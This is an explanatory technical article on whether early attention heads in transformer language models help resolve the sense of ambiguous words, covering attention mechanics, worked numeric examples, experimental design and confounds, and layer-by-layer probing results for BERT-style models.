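# How early attention heads help a transformer settle the sense of an ambiguous word

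## Ambiguous words and the workings of an attention head

A word form is lexically ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. For example, "bank" means a financial institution in "the bank approved the loan" and a strip of ground in "the bank of the river was muddy". A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a fixed vector, a list of numbers, for each one. "Bank" gets the same vector in both sentences, so the model has to use information from the other words to distinguish the two meanings.

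Attention heads in a transformer let one token take in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The claim under study is that heads in the early layers carry information from context words to the ambiguous word, and so help settle its sense. This idea comes partly from *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), which broke the vectors inside a transformer down into recurring patterns. The patterns that mattered most in early layers usually matched one specific word meaning, such as "left" in the sense of leaving. That finding does not show which components within the layers are responsible. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, investigated this question in individual heads of Pythia, a family of language models.

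### Kinds of ambiguity and kinds of cue

Word sense disambiguation is the task of picking the intended meaning of an ambiguous word, called the target word. In *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a sentence about Sirius, the brightest "star" in the night sky. The target word is "star", and a system must choose its astronomical sense over its celebrity sense.

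A homonym has unrelated meanings, like the bark of a tree and the bark of a dog, while a polysemous word has related ones, like a pet chicken and a roast chicken. Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, cite estimates that about 7% of English word forms are homonyms and as many as 84% are polysemous. The distinction between the two is blurry. Trott and Bergen counted a word as a homonym if a dictionary gave its meanings separate entries, as with "bat", and as polysemous if the dictionary listed them under one entry, as with "lamb" the animal and the meat. Their two dictionaries disagreed about "drill", and for three other words, neither dictionary separated the meanings at all.

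"Bank" is a convenient but slightly misleading example. In their survey of the field, Ide and Véronis (1998) complained of a "bank model" in which researchers expected the senses of every word to separate as cleanly as the money and riverside senses of "bank", though most words don't divide this way. A head that separates the two senses of "bank" may do much less for "lamb", whose animal and meat senses are closely related.

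The words that indicate an ambiguous word's sense also fall into two kinds. A local cue stands next to the ambiguous word or has a grammatical tie to it, as "marinated" does in "marinated lamb". A domain cue can stand anywhere in the context and signals the subject matter, as "loan" or "interest" does for the financial "bank". The distinction is older than transformers, and which kind is more useful depends on the word. Leacock, Miller and Chodorow, in *Using Corpus Statistics and WordNet Relations for Sense Identification*, built a statistical classifier that could use nearby words, topic words from a wider window, or both. Nearby words gave higher accuracy than topic words for the verb "serve" (78% against 68%) and the adjective "hard" (83% against 60%), but lower accuracy for the noun "line" (67% against 78%).

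Local cues are reliable but often absent. Leacock and colleagues review a 1993 study by David Yarowsky in which a word with two senses had the same sense in a given word pairing 90 to 99% of the time, but such pairings covered only 29% of cases. Domain cues are more common but can suggest the wrong sense. Ide and Véronis give the example of a lawyer who stops at the bar for a drink, where "lawyer" suggests the legal sense of "bar". They also doubt that local and domain context are separate, and suggest treating them as a continuum of distance from the ambiguous word. "River" in "river bank" is both a local cue and a domain cue.

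An attention head could help settle a word's sense by taking information from a nearby word or by averaging over a whole passage. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that attention in early layers concentrates on nearby tokens, while *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies heads whose attention spreads widely and depends little on content.

### From token embedding to attention head

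A token's embedding is the vector that a model looks up for it. Some models add to this vector before the first layer. BERT, a widely studied model from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), adds one vector for the token's position and another for which of two input passages it belongs to. Only the token embedding is the same in every sentence, so "bank" as the second token and "bank" as the sixth start with slightly different vectors even if they have the same meaning. Many newer models, including Pythia, add nothing before the first layer. They use position inside the attention heads, where it affects how much one token attends to another. Position can therefore influence the vector for "bank" in either kind of model, so a careful test keeps it fixed.

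From there on, each layer adds to the vector twice. Its attention heads first add information from other positions, and its feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, then adds the result of processing each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream. It consists of the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. BERT also rescales the total after each addition, so its vector is not a simple running sum. A token's contextual embedding is its vector at a given layer, once context has gone into it.

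A feed-forward layer cannot read from other positions, so by construction, some attention head must have brought in any information from the context that appears in the vector for "bank". We still need evidence of which heads did so, whether they are in early layers, and whether they carried the sense itself or something that merely accompanies it. A head may also add only a weak signal that the next feed-forward layer turns into a large difference. A rise in sense separation, meaning how much further apart a word's vectors lie when its senses differ than when they agree, is therefore the joint product of attention and feed-forward layers.

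Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To find how much "bank" should take from "loan", the head multiplies the query of "bank" with the key of "loan" (a dot product) and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. This gives a score. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The head adds up the values of all the tokens in proportion to them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write this for all tokens at once:

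softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. The scores are divided by √d because dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the gradient through the softmax almost zero. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts the mixture back to the width of the residual stream.

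Elhage and colleagues regroup the four matrices into two circuits that one can study separately. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where a token attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and how it changes the receiving token. One can freeze the attention weights and examine the copying alone. The heads of a layer work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream, so one can also describe each head's contribution separately.

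### "Bank" in numbers

As a small example with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, a money axis and a river axis, and "bank" starts at (1, 1), halfway between them. The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The cosine of "bank" with each axis is 0.71.

In the five-token sentence "the bank approved the loan", one head's QK circuit gives "loan" a score of 2 for the query of "bank", after the division by √d, and gives each of the other four tokens a score of 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the exponentials of the five scores sum to about 11.39. "Loan" therefore gets an attention weight of 7.39/11.39, or about 0.65, and the other four tokens get about 0.09 each.

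The OV circuit maps "loan" to (1, −1), which points towards money and away from river, and maps the other tokens to zero. The head therefore adds 0.65 × (1, −1) to "bank", which moves it to (1.65, 0.35) and raises its cosine with the money axis from 0.71 to 0.98.

The next two cases keep the same attention weights and change only the OV circuit. If "loan" contributes (0.1, −0.1), "bank" barely moves and its cosine with money reaches 0.75. If "loan" contributes (−1, 1), "bank" ends at (0.35, 1.65) and the cosine falls to 0.21, so the head attends to the right word but pushes the target towards the wrong sense. A picture of the attention weights would look the same in all three cases.

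Real models do something like the weak version. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT's attention weights with the length of the vectors its heads add. The marker that separates two passages in BERT's input receives very large weights, but most of that attention adds almost nothing, because the vectors that heads take from the marker are short. These vectors tend to be shortest where the weight is largest (a rank correlation of −0.69).

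### Which words a token can attend to

In the example, "bank" takes information from a word that comes after it. BERT allows this because every token can attend to tokens on both sides. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

In GPT-style models, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as now in wide use, a token cannot attend to later tokens. These models learn by predicting the next word, so they must not have access to it in advance. A causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. In "the bank approved the loan", the token "bank" can attend only to "the" and to itself. With the invented numbers, those two get half the attention each and contribute nothing, so "bank" stays at (1, 1).

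Adding layers does not help because, as *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) points out, a token's vector in such a model contains nothing from later tokens, even at the last layer. The paper's remedy is to feed in the text twice, so that the second "bank" can attend to the first "loan". Using a sentence in which the cue precedes the target, such as "the loan came from the bank", also works. The model can still use the original sentence, because "loan" can attend back to "bank" and combine the two, but this happens at the position of "loan", so a test that examines only the vector for "bank" will miss it.

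Rivière and Trott studied Pythia models, which are GPT-style, so they used only 504 of the 672 sentence pairs in Trott and Bergen's dataset. They kept the nouns, where the cue comes before the ambiguous word ("marinated lamb"), and dropped the verbs, where it comes after ("broke the promise").

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied three GPT-style models, in part by moving the vector of an ambiguous word from one sentence into another. One of their example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", which differ only in the last word. Because the causal mask stops a word from attending to later words, the two vectors for "bank" are identical at every layer, and swapping them changes nothing. The model can separate the two senses only from the last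 word onward.

### What counts as early

Here, an early layer is one in roughly the first third of the network. That covers the first 4 of 12 layers in BERT-base and GPT-2 Small, the first 9 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, and the first 21 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. The cut-off is a convention. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* gives some support for it by proposing an opening stage in which the model merges neighbouring tokens into coherent units, but it also describes the boundaries between stages as fuzzy. Rivière and Trott use "early" more strictly. They call layers 1 to 4 of the 24 in Pythia-410M relatively early, counting from 1.

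*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* found models so sensitive to the removal of the first layer that the paper treats this layer as an extension of the embedding. Damaging it disrupts nearly everything downstream, including disambiguation, so a loss of disambiguation after such damage is weak evidence that the layer specialises in word senses.

Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, so "layer 3" can mean the fourth layer or the third.

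### What a claim about a head has to show

To say that a head mediates some behaviour is to make a claim about cause and effect inside the model, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) insists. For "this head disambiguates words", the claim comes to four requirements:

1. The sense can be read from the target's vector. If the vectors for the two senses of "bank" do not differ in any systematic way by that layer, there is nothing yet for the head to explain.
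2. The head attends to the cue. "Loan" should get more of the attention from "bank" than a neutral word in the same place would.
3. What the head writes moves the vector towards the right sense. This depends on the OV circuit as well as the attention weights.
4. The model's later behaviour depends on that movement. Disabling the head, or replacing its output, should make the model continue the text as if "bank" had its other meaning, or as if it could not tell.

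Each of these can hold without the others. The invented head attended to the cue but pushed "bank" in the wrong direction, towards the river. A vector can also reveal the sense because of some other head. From the second layer on, information about the cue can reach "bank" indirectly, when one head moves it from "loan" to "approved" and a later head moves it from "approved" to "bank". The later head passes on information from "loan" without attending to "loan" itself. So a head's failure to attend to the cue counts against the simple version of the claim, but it doesn't prove that the head contributes nothing.

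Early work treated attention weights as showing what a model relied on, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the experiments that undermined this reading. But interventions need care too. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for heads with specific roles in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using simple tasks such as adding and subtracting clock times. A set of five heads in a Qwen model looked very promising. Removing the set cut the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on time problems and by at most 0.486 on any other task. Task information could be read from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

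Then Quirke copied that head's state from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. If the head carried "add", the answer should have shifted towards the sum. The log-probability of the source problem's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in the control, where both problems called for the same operation. The head was carrying general information about the prompt rather than anything specific to addition.

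Quirke tested arithmetic rather than ambiguous words, but the same error can occur with both. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the general point that information can be present at a site, and the site can affect the output, without the model using that information there. The paper calls for a control matched to the exact variable in the claim. For word sense, that means swapping the head's output between two sentences that use "bank" in the same sense, as well as between a sentence about money and one about a river. If the same-sense swap changes the model's predictions as much as the other swap does, the effect is not evidence that the head carries the sense.

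## Choosing the words and sentences to test

Every test of an attention head compares its behaviour across sentences, so the choice of sentences limits what the results can show. Suppose a test uses twenty sentences about banks and loans and twenty about river banks. If "bank" ends every river sentence and none of the loan sentences, a head that responds only to position will separate the two groups perfectly, and no analysis of those forty sentences can distinguish it from a head that responds to meaning. Results may also not extend to other kinds of words, since a head found using ambiguous nouns that follow adjectives may do nothing for ambiguous verbs.

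### Three sources of sentences

SemCor, which dates from 1993, consists of ordinary English text in which annotators labelled 226,036 words with their senses in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. It suits questions about how a model handles natural text. But two SemCor sentences with "bank" may differ in length, grammar and topic as well as in sense. Loureiro and colleagues also point out that many senses have few examples or none.

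Some of the labels are also wrong. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, relabelled all of SemCor with recent language models and retrained three older disambiguation systems on the result. The systems scored several points higher on test sets that were not relabelled. Even a correct label can mislead if it depends on text that the model never receives. In one of the paper's test sentences, "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", "study" could mean the activity or the written document. Only the next sentence, which mentions a report, shows which is meant.

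Researchers can still use SemCor's sense labels to control the mix of senses in their test sentences. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) assembled sets of ten sentences for each word. One set used a single sense, a balanced set spread the sentences over the word's senses, and a third was random. The most common sense accounted for 71% of sentences in the random sets on average, compared with 47% in the balanced sets.

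Word-in-Context, or WiC, asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, instead of asking for its sense from a list. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) took the sentences from usage examples in WordNet and two other lexical resources. The "bed" of a river and the "bed" someone sleeps in form a "different" pair, while two sentences about a "window" of time form a "same" pair. Half the pairs are of each kind, so guessing scores 50%. People scored 80%, and the larger BERT model scored 65.5% using only a cut-off on the cosine between the target word's two vectors.

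A model can do well on WiC without paying much attention to the target word. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, hid the target from BERT and trained it on the contexts alone. BERT still reached 65%, while people managed 61%. They express the reliance on context as

(C − L) / (F − L)

where C is the accuracy with the target hidden, F the accuracy with the full input, and L the accuracy with everything hidden, when the model can learn only how common each answer is. A value of 1 means that the target word adds nothing, and BERT on WiC came close to 1. In one pair, "breed" occurs in "a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "the breed of tulip", and the right answer is "different". With the word hidden, a human annotator guessed "type" and so answered "same". BERT answered "different" for "breed", for the gap and for "type". A head that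 seems useful on WiC may therefore be helping the model to compare two topics, whatever the target word is.

RAW-C, Trott and Bergen's dataset, uses constructed sentences instead of natural text to control the context. Each of its 112 words appears in four short sentences, two per sense, which usually differ in a single word. For "bat", the sentences are "He saw a fruit bat" and the same sentence with "furry", "wooden" or "baseball" in place of "fruit". The four sentences form six pairs, two with the same sense and four with different senses, which gives 672 pairs in all. Each pair has an average human rating instead of a yes-or-no label, on a five-point scale from "totally unrelated" to "same meaning". The original paper numbers the scale 0 to 4, while Rivière and Trott number it 1 to 5. On the 1-to-5 numbering, the median rating was 5 for the same sense, 3 for different senses of a polysemous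 word and 1 for different senses of a homonym. RAW-C therefore measures how far a meaning shifts as well as whether it does. However, its range of sentences is narrow, since nearly all of them are short and contain only one cue.

### Coarse and fine senses

WordNet divides meanings very finely. Loureiro and colleagues note that it lists eight senses of the noun "star", two of which refer to the celestial body and differ only in whether it is visible from Earth at night. They built a coarser dataset, CoarseWSD-20, from Wikipedia sentences. It covers 20 nouns, including "bank", whose senses people can easily tell apart.

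Success with coarse senses does not guarantee success with fine ones, because the two can require different information. The senses of "bank" belong to different subject areas, so a head that gathers domain cues such as "loan" and "river" could separate them. But the two senses of "study" appear in the same articles among the same scientific words, so such a head would gather nearly the same cues for both.

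People find fine senses hard too. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs with closely related senses from WiC, and people scored only 57% on a sample of the discarded pairs. Philippov and colleagues asked three lexicographers to label 363 difficult test items independently. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Merging fine senses into coarser groups raised both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy. The best model they tested chose the right WordNet sense 95.6% of the time on their full corrected benchmark, but it was given the list of senses to choose from.

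In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) argue that WiC is harder than choosing a sense from a list, partly because the task doesn't specify how finely to divide meanings. They tested six open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on CoarseWSD-20, on 2,798 same-or-different pairs made from it, and on 1,185 new pairs with fine WordNet senses. The models explained their reasoning before answering.

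| Task | No list of senses | List of senses given |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the coarse sense in one sentence | – | 92.7% |
| Same or different, coarse senses | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Same or different, fine senses | 66.8% | 71.4% |

Most errors on the coarse pairs were on the "same" pairs. Without a list, the models recognised only 66.4% of these, compared with 93.5% of the "different" pairs. Zhou and colleagues then had people review 140 errors on the fine pairs, and they agreed with the model in 76 cases. The list also gives the model extra information about the word, so granularity doesn't explain all of the improvement. The gap between 84.9% and 92.7% remains even with the same list, which suggests that comparing two uses adds difficulty.

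In a study of attention heads, a WiC error is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the sense. Researchers should decide in advance which senses count as different, and report results for homonyms and closely related senses separately.

### Adding context: "may" and "must"

Some sentences leave the sense open. "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation or a guess about where Alex is. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, used "may" and "must" to measure how much added context helps. For each sense they averaged a model's vectors for the word over labelled examples, then assigned every new occurrence to the nearer average. They tested seven models on four datasets:

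- sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, without context;
- sentences from recordings of mothers playing with young children;
- the same recorded sentences, preceded by up to five earlier adult utterances;
- 160 constructed items whose intended sense 25 adults had confirmed.

Adding the earlier utterances raised GPT-2's accuracy on "must" from 42% to 73%, and Pythia-6.9B's from 60% to 78%. RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, rose from 86% to 94% on "must" but fell from 85% to 82% on "may", for which there were only 32 sentences. On the constructed items, these three models scored between 93% and 100%. Four much smaller models, with 13 to 15 million parameters, scored between 38% and 74%.

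Başar and colleagues also removed parts of the constructed items. A typical item has a background sentence, then a clause such as "the princess declares", then "that the dwarfs must too". GPT-2's accuracy on "must" fell from 97% to 90% without the background sentence and to 78% without the clause about the princess, so the nearer cue mattered more. But deleting text also moves "must" to an earlier position, and nobody checked whether people still understood the shortened items as intended. Replacing the text with neutral words of the same length would be a better test because it would keep "must" in the same position. The vectors came from each model's last four layers, so the experiment shows how context affects the whole model but not which early heads, if any, contribute to that effect.

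### How sentences can imitate a disambiguating head

**Position of the target.** If the ambiguous word's position varies with its sense, a head that passes on information about position will seem to separate the senses. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) traces much of position's effect on the vectors in BERT-style models to a few components of each vector, and reports that clipping these components makes a word's vectors in different sentences more alike. Keeping the position fixed requires counting tokens rather than words, since a rare word may be split into several tokens.

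**Part of speech.** A head that distinguishes nouns from verbs will separate "rose" the flower from "rose" the past tense of "rise", even if it can't distinguish two senses of a noun. RAW-C avoids this problem by keeping each target's part of speech and inflection constant. The cue's part of speech also matters, because a head may respond only to adjectives. Rivière and Trott therefore wrote extra sentences in which a verb gives the sense, such as "polished the case" and "filed the case". Mixing noun and verb targets would also distort a comparison of cue types. *Exploring automatic word sense disambiguation with decision lists and the Web* reports that, across SemCor, topic words were more precise than local context for nouns (81% against 78%) but less precise for verbs (57% against 61%), the same contrast that Leacock and colleagues found between "line" and "serve".

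**Word frequency.** *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that the cosine between two BERT vectors of the same word tends to be lower for common words, even after allowing for their number of senses. Ambiguous words are more common than unambiguous ones, so their vectors will look more spread out even if no head is separating senses. In Garí Soler and Apidianaki's experiments, a classifier given only a word's frequency could tell whether the word had several senses 77% of the time, compared with 79% for the best classifier using BERT's vectors. Comparing two senses of one word holds the target's frequency constant, and any unambiguous control word should be about as common as the target. Cue words also need to be matched for frequency, or a head that attends to rare words will look like a head that finds cues.

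In RAW-C's noun sentences, the cue comes directly before the target, so a head that always attends to the previous token will give "marinated" a large weight in "marinated lamb", just as it gives "the" a large weight in "the lamb". Rivière and Trott controlled for this in two ways. They subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token from its attention to the cue, and they inserted a phrase such as "kind of" between the cue and the target. If a head then switched from the cue to "of", it had been following position.

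Domain cues usually lie further from the target word than local cues do, so a head that attends only to the last few tokens will appear to specialise in local cues, even though the kind of cue doesn't affect its attention. Researchers can rule this out by moving the same cue nearer to the target or further from it while keeping the target's position fixed.

When one sense of a word dominates, a model can often choose correctly without using context. On Philippov and colleagues' benchmark, always choosing the sense that WordNet lists as most frequent is right 61.6% of the time. Models have similar defaults. On the debate and subtitle sentences, GPT-2 identified 99% of the cases in which "must" expressed obligation or a related sense, but only 8% of those in which it expressed a guess. A head that pushed every "bank" towards the money sense would help with most ordinary sentences, and removing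 it would lower accuracy, just as removing a disambiguating head would. Experiments can control for this by using equal numbers of sentences for each sense, scoring the senses separately, and including sentences with no cue, which reveal the default.

### A crossed set for "bat"

The small set below varies the kind of cue and the sense independently. Each cell with a cue has two versions, so the wording can change while the sense stays the same.

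| Cue | Animal | Sports equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Local | In the photo she saw the *furry* / *winged* bat | In the photo she saw the *wooden* / *metal* bat |
| Domain | In the *cave* / *zoo* she saw the large bat | In the *stadium* / *ballpark* she saw the large bat |
| None | In the photo she saw the large bat | (the same sentence) |

"Bat" is the eighth word in every sentence, and the cue always comes before it, so the set also works for GPT-style models. The row without a cue has only one sentence because nothing in it selects a sense. A second copy of the set replaces "bat" with "armchair", which has one ordinary meaning and fits all the same cues. Each noun has nine sentences. Before using the sentences, the investigator should check the token counts and ask a few people what "bat" means in each one.

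The local row tests whether a change of sense does more than a change of wording. "Furry" and "wooden" differ in sense as well as wording, while "furry" and "winged" differ only in wording. For each noun, one takes

gap = average distance between the two columns − average distance within a column

where the distance is between the noun's vectors at a given layer. "Armchair" will have a gap too, since a furry armchair is unlike a wooden one. Suppose the two averages are 0.30 and 0.12 for "bat", and 0.20 and 0.11 for "armchair". The gaps are 0.18 and 0.09, so half the apparent sense separation for "bat" also occurs with a noun that has no senses to separate. Comparing gaps is safer than comparing raw distances. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word vary more than those for a single-sense word, even when all the sentences use one sense.

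In the domain row, the word before the noun is always "large". A head that attends only to the previous token cannot get information directly from "cave" or "stadium", so any gap in the first layer must come from heads that attend further back. This inference is less certain in later layers, because "large" may by then carry information from "cave". To test distance alone, one can reorder the sentence as "She saw in the cave the large bat". "Bat" is still the eighth word, but "cave" is now three words before it instead of five.

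If the vector for "bat" in the sentence without a cue lies close to the sports vectors, sport is probably the model's default sense, and the animal sentences are the harder test. The sentence also provides a baseline for attention, since "large" fills the same slot as "furry", and "photo" the same slot as "cave". A head that responds to cues should give "furry" more weight than "large" when the noun is "bat". If the difference is just as big for "armchair", the head is responding to informative adjectives in general, whether or not the noun is ambiguous.

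Finally, a sentence can set the two kinds of cue against each other, as in "In the cave she saw the wooden bat". People will usually follow the adjective here. A head that gathers domain words should still push "bat" towards the animal, while one that relies on the local cue should push it towards sport.

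## Comparing a word's vectors by distance and nearest neighbour

Once the sentences are chosen, an investigator can look for the layer at which the target word's vectors start to differ by sense. The simplest method needs no training: run each sentence through the model, record the target's vector after every layer, and check whether vectors for the same sense are closer together than vectors for different senses.

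### Measuring the distances

Researchers first have to find the target word's vector. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, recommend locating the word by its character position in the text. This is more reliable than searching for it among the tokens, because some models use different tokens for the same word depending on where it occurs. If the model splits the word into several tokens, researchers usually average their vectors. If the vectors for different senses of "bat" already differ at the embedding layer by more than position can explain, something is wrong with the data.

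The usual measure of similarity between two vectors x and y is the cosine:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|), where x · y is the dot product and |x| is the length of x. The cosine distance is 1 − cos(x, y). Dividing by the lengths is useful because a vector's length can depend on the word's frequency or position as well as its meaning.

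One can then average the distances within each sense and between senses, as in the gap for "bat" and "armchair". The silhouette score puts the same comparison on a fixed scale. For a single occurrence it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other occurrences with the same sense, and b is the average distance to occurrences with the other sense. An occurrence with a = 0.12 and b = 0.30 scores 0.6. A score near 0 means no separation, and a negative score means that the occurrence lies closer to the wrong sense. For words with three or more senses, the standard formula takes b from the nearest other sense only, so two similar senses pull each other's scores down while an isolated one looks unusually clean. Marques and colleagues avoid this by scoring two groups at a time.

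Another approach is to assign a sense to each new occurrence and count the correct answers. The nearest-neighbour method copies the sense of the most similar labelled occurrence, or takes a vote among the k most similar. The centroid method first averages the labelled vectors of each sense,

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

and then chooses the sense whose average, or centroid, has the highest cosine with the new vector.

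For example, suppose that "bank" has vectors with a money axis and a river axis, as before, and that a new occurrence has the vector (3, 4). Six other occurrences already have labels:

| Labelled sense | Vector | Cosine with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | (4, 0) | 0.60 |
| Financial | (4, 1) | 0.78 |
| Financial | (3, 3) | 0.99 |
| River | (1, 3) | 0.95 |
| River | (1, 4) | 0.92 |
| River | (0, 4) | 0.80 |

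The single nearest neighbour is (3, 3), which gives "financial", but two of the three nearest neighbours are river vectors, so using three gives "river". The centroids are (3.67, 1.33) for the financial sense and (0.67, 3.67) for the river sense. Their cosines with the test vector are 0.84 and 0.89, so the centroid method also gives "river". The unusual financial vector might come from a sentence about a bank building beside a river. Such cases can mislead the single-neighbour method more easily than the centroid method. But the centroid method works badly if one sense occurs in two very different kinds of context, because the average then falls between them. An investigator should choose a method before seeing the results and keep near-copies of the test sentences out of the labelled set.

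### The first studies of BERT

In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019), Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour method to BERT-large, which has 24 layers. They joined the vectors from the last four layers and gave each test word the sense of its most similar labelled occurrence. The method reached F1 scores of 76.1 on Senseval-2 and 78.6 on Senseval-3, two older test sets that come with many labelled examples per word. (F1 combines precision and recall, and can be read here much like percentage accuracy.) Always choosing the most frequent sense gave 54.8 and 59.0, and the best earlier systems had reached 66.9 and 73.4.

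The method did less well when labelled examples were scarce. One test set used fine-grained WordNet senses and had no training sentences of its own, so the labelled sentences came from SemCor or WordNet definitions. The method scored at most 63.2 on this set, against 71.4 for the best trained system. SemCor has about 7 examples per word and sense, while Senseval-3 has about 33.

Individual matches show what makes two vectors similar. Wiedemann and colleagues found that BERT correctly matched "along the banks" of one river with "along the banks" of another. But for a sentence about guns along a river bank, the nearest neighbour described a marine taking cover behind a grass bank. This match counted as wrong because WordNet lists sloping land and a long ridge as different senses. The two sentences shared a military setting as well as a similar sense. Because the vectors came from the last four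 layers, these results don't show where in the network the senses began to separate.

*Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) looks at individual layers of BERT-base. Its visualisation tool, Context Atlas, collects 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word and plots the word's vectors at any layer as points on a two-dimensional map. At the first layer, the points for "happy" form a spiral ordered by the word's position in the sentence. The points for "class", however, are already grouped by meaning at that layer, and in the last layer they form separate clusters for social classes, school classes and class-action lawsuits.

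Coenen and colleagues suggested two explanations for the early groups but tested neither. The senses of "class" might occur with very different vocabularies, or BERT might have learned that certain words change the meaning of "class". Only the second explanation would be specific to ambiguity. If the first is correct, the vectors of an unambiguous control word such as "armchair" would also separate if its contexts varied as much.

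They also measured disambiguation with centroids built from SemCor. BERT-base's final-layer vectors gave an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense, and accuracy rose with every layer. For words missing from the training data, the method used the most frequent sense, so part of the score did not depend on BERT's vectors.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested whether a word's vectors reflect how many senses it has. They took 418 words with one sense and 418 with several, and averaged the cosines between all pairs of a word's ten occurrences. At every layer of BERT-base, the average was highest for single-sense words, followed by ambiguous words in sentences that all used one sense, then in random sentences, and finally in sentences balanced across senses. The mix of senses therefore affects the vectors from the first layer on. At that layer, however, BERT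 did not significantly distinguish words with four to six senses from words with more.

The average similarity fell through most of the network and then rose near the end, which Garí Soler and Apidianaki attribute to BERT recovering information about the original token to predict it. They also grouped the vectors of 56 words into clusters and compared the clusters' silhouette scores with how well people agreed about similarities between the words' uses. The correlation strengthened with depth, reaching 0.69 at layer 10 of 12. The vectors of words whose uses people can sort easily, such as "rock" the stone and "rock" the music, tend to form clearer clusters.

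### Newer results, layer by layer

In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) ran the centroid method at each layer of five 12-layer BERT-style models. They used only ambiguous words and only senses with at least five examples, built the centroids from 80% of the occurrences, and tested on the rest. The F1 scores below are for SemCor, with layers counted from 1.

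| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | 46.7 | 52.7 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-base | 49.1 | 59.6 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 65.6 | 10 |
| ELECTRA-base | 48.2 | 61.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 67.0 | 9 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 49.0 | 62.0 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 69.6 | 55.2 | 7 and 8 |

All four models improve most in the early layers. By layer 4, BERT had made 72% of its total gain between layer 1 and its best layer, and DeBERTa had made 89%. The embedding layer has no score, so the results don't show how much the first layer contributed.

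These results depend on the choice of sentences. With examples from the Oxford Dictionary of English, BERT's scores rose from 71.3 at layer 1 to 88.7 at layer 11, and only 53% of the gain had occurred by layer 4. Words had about the same number of senses in both datasets, and the difference in scores remained when exactly five examples were used per sense. Teglia and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the dictionary examples, which are more alike within each sense and may be less realistic than SemCor's.

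They also measured sense separation directly in DeBERTa. On SemCor, the average cosine (multiplied by 100) at layer 1 was 83.4 for same-sense pairs and 80.3 for different-sense pairs, a gap of 3.1. The gap grew to 10.0 at layer 4 and 12.8 at layer 7, then shrank to 3.2 at layer 12. For the dictionary, the reported layer 1 averages were 83.4 for same-sense pairs and 26.1 for different-sense pairs. These figures are hard to accept, because the centroid method should rarely fail with a gap that large, yet it scored only 72.8 there.

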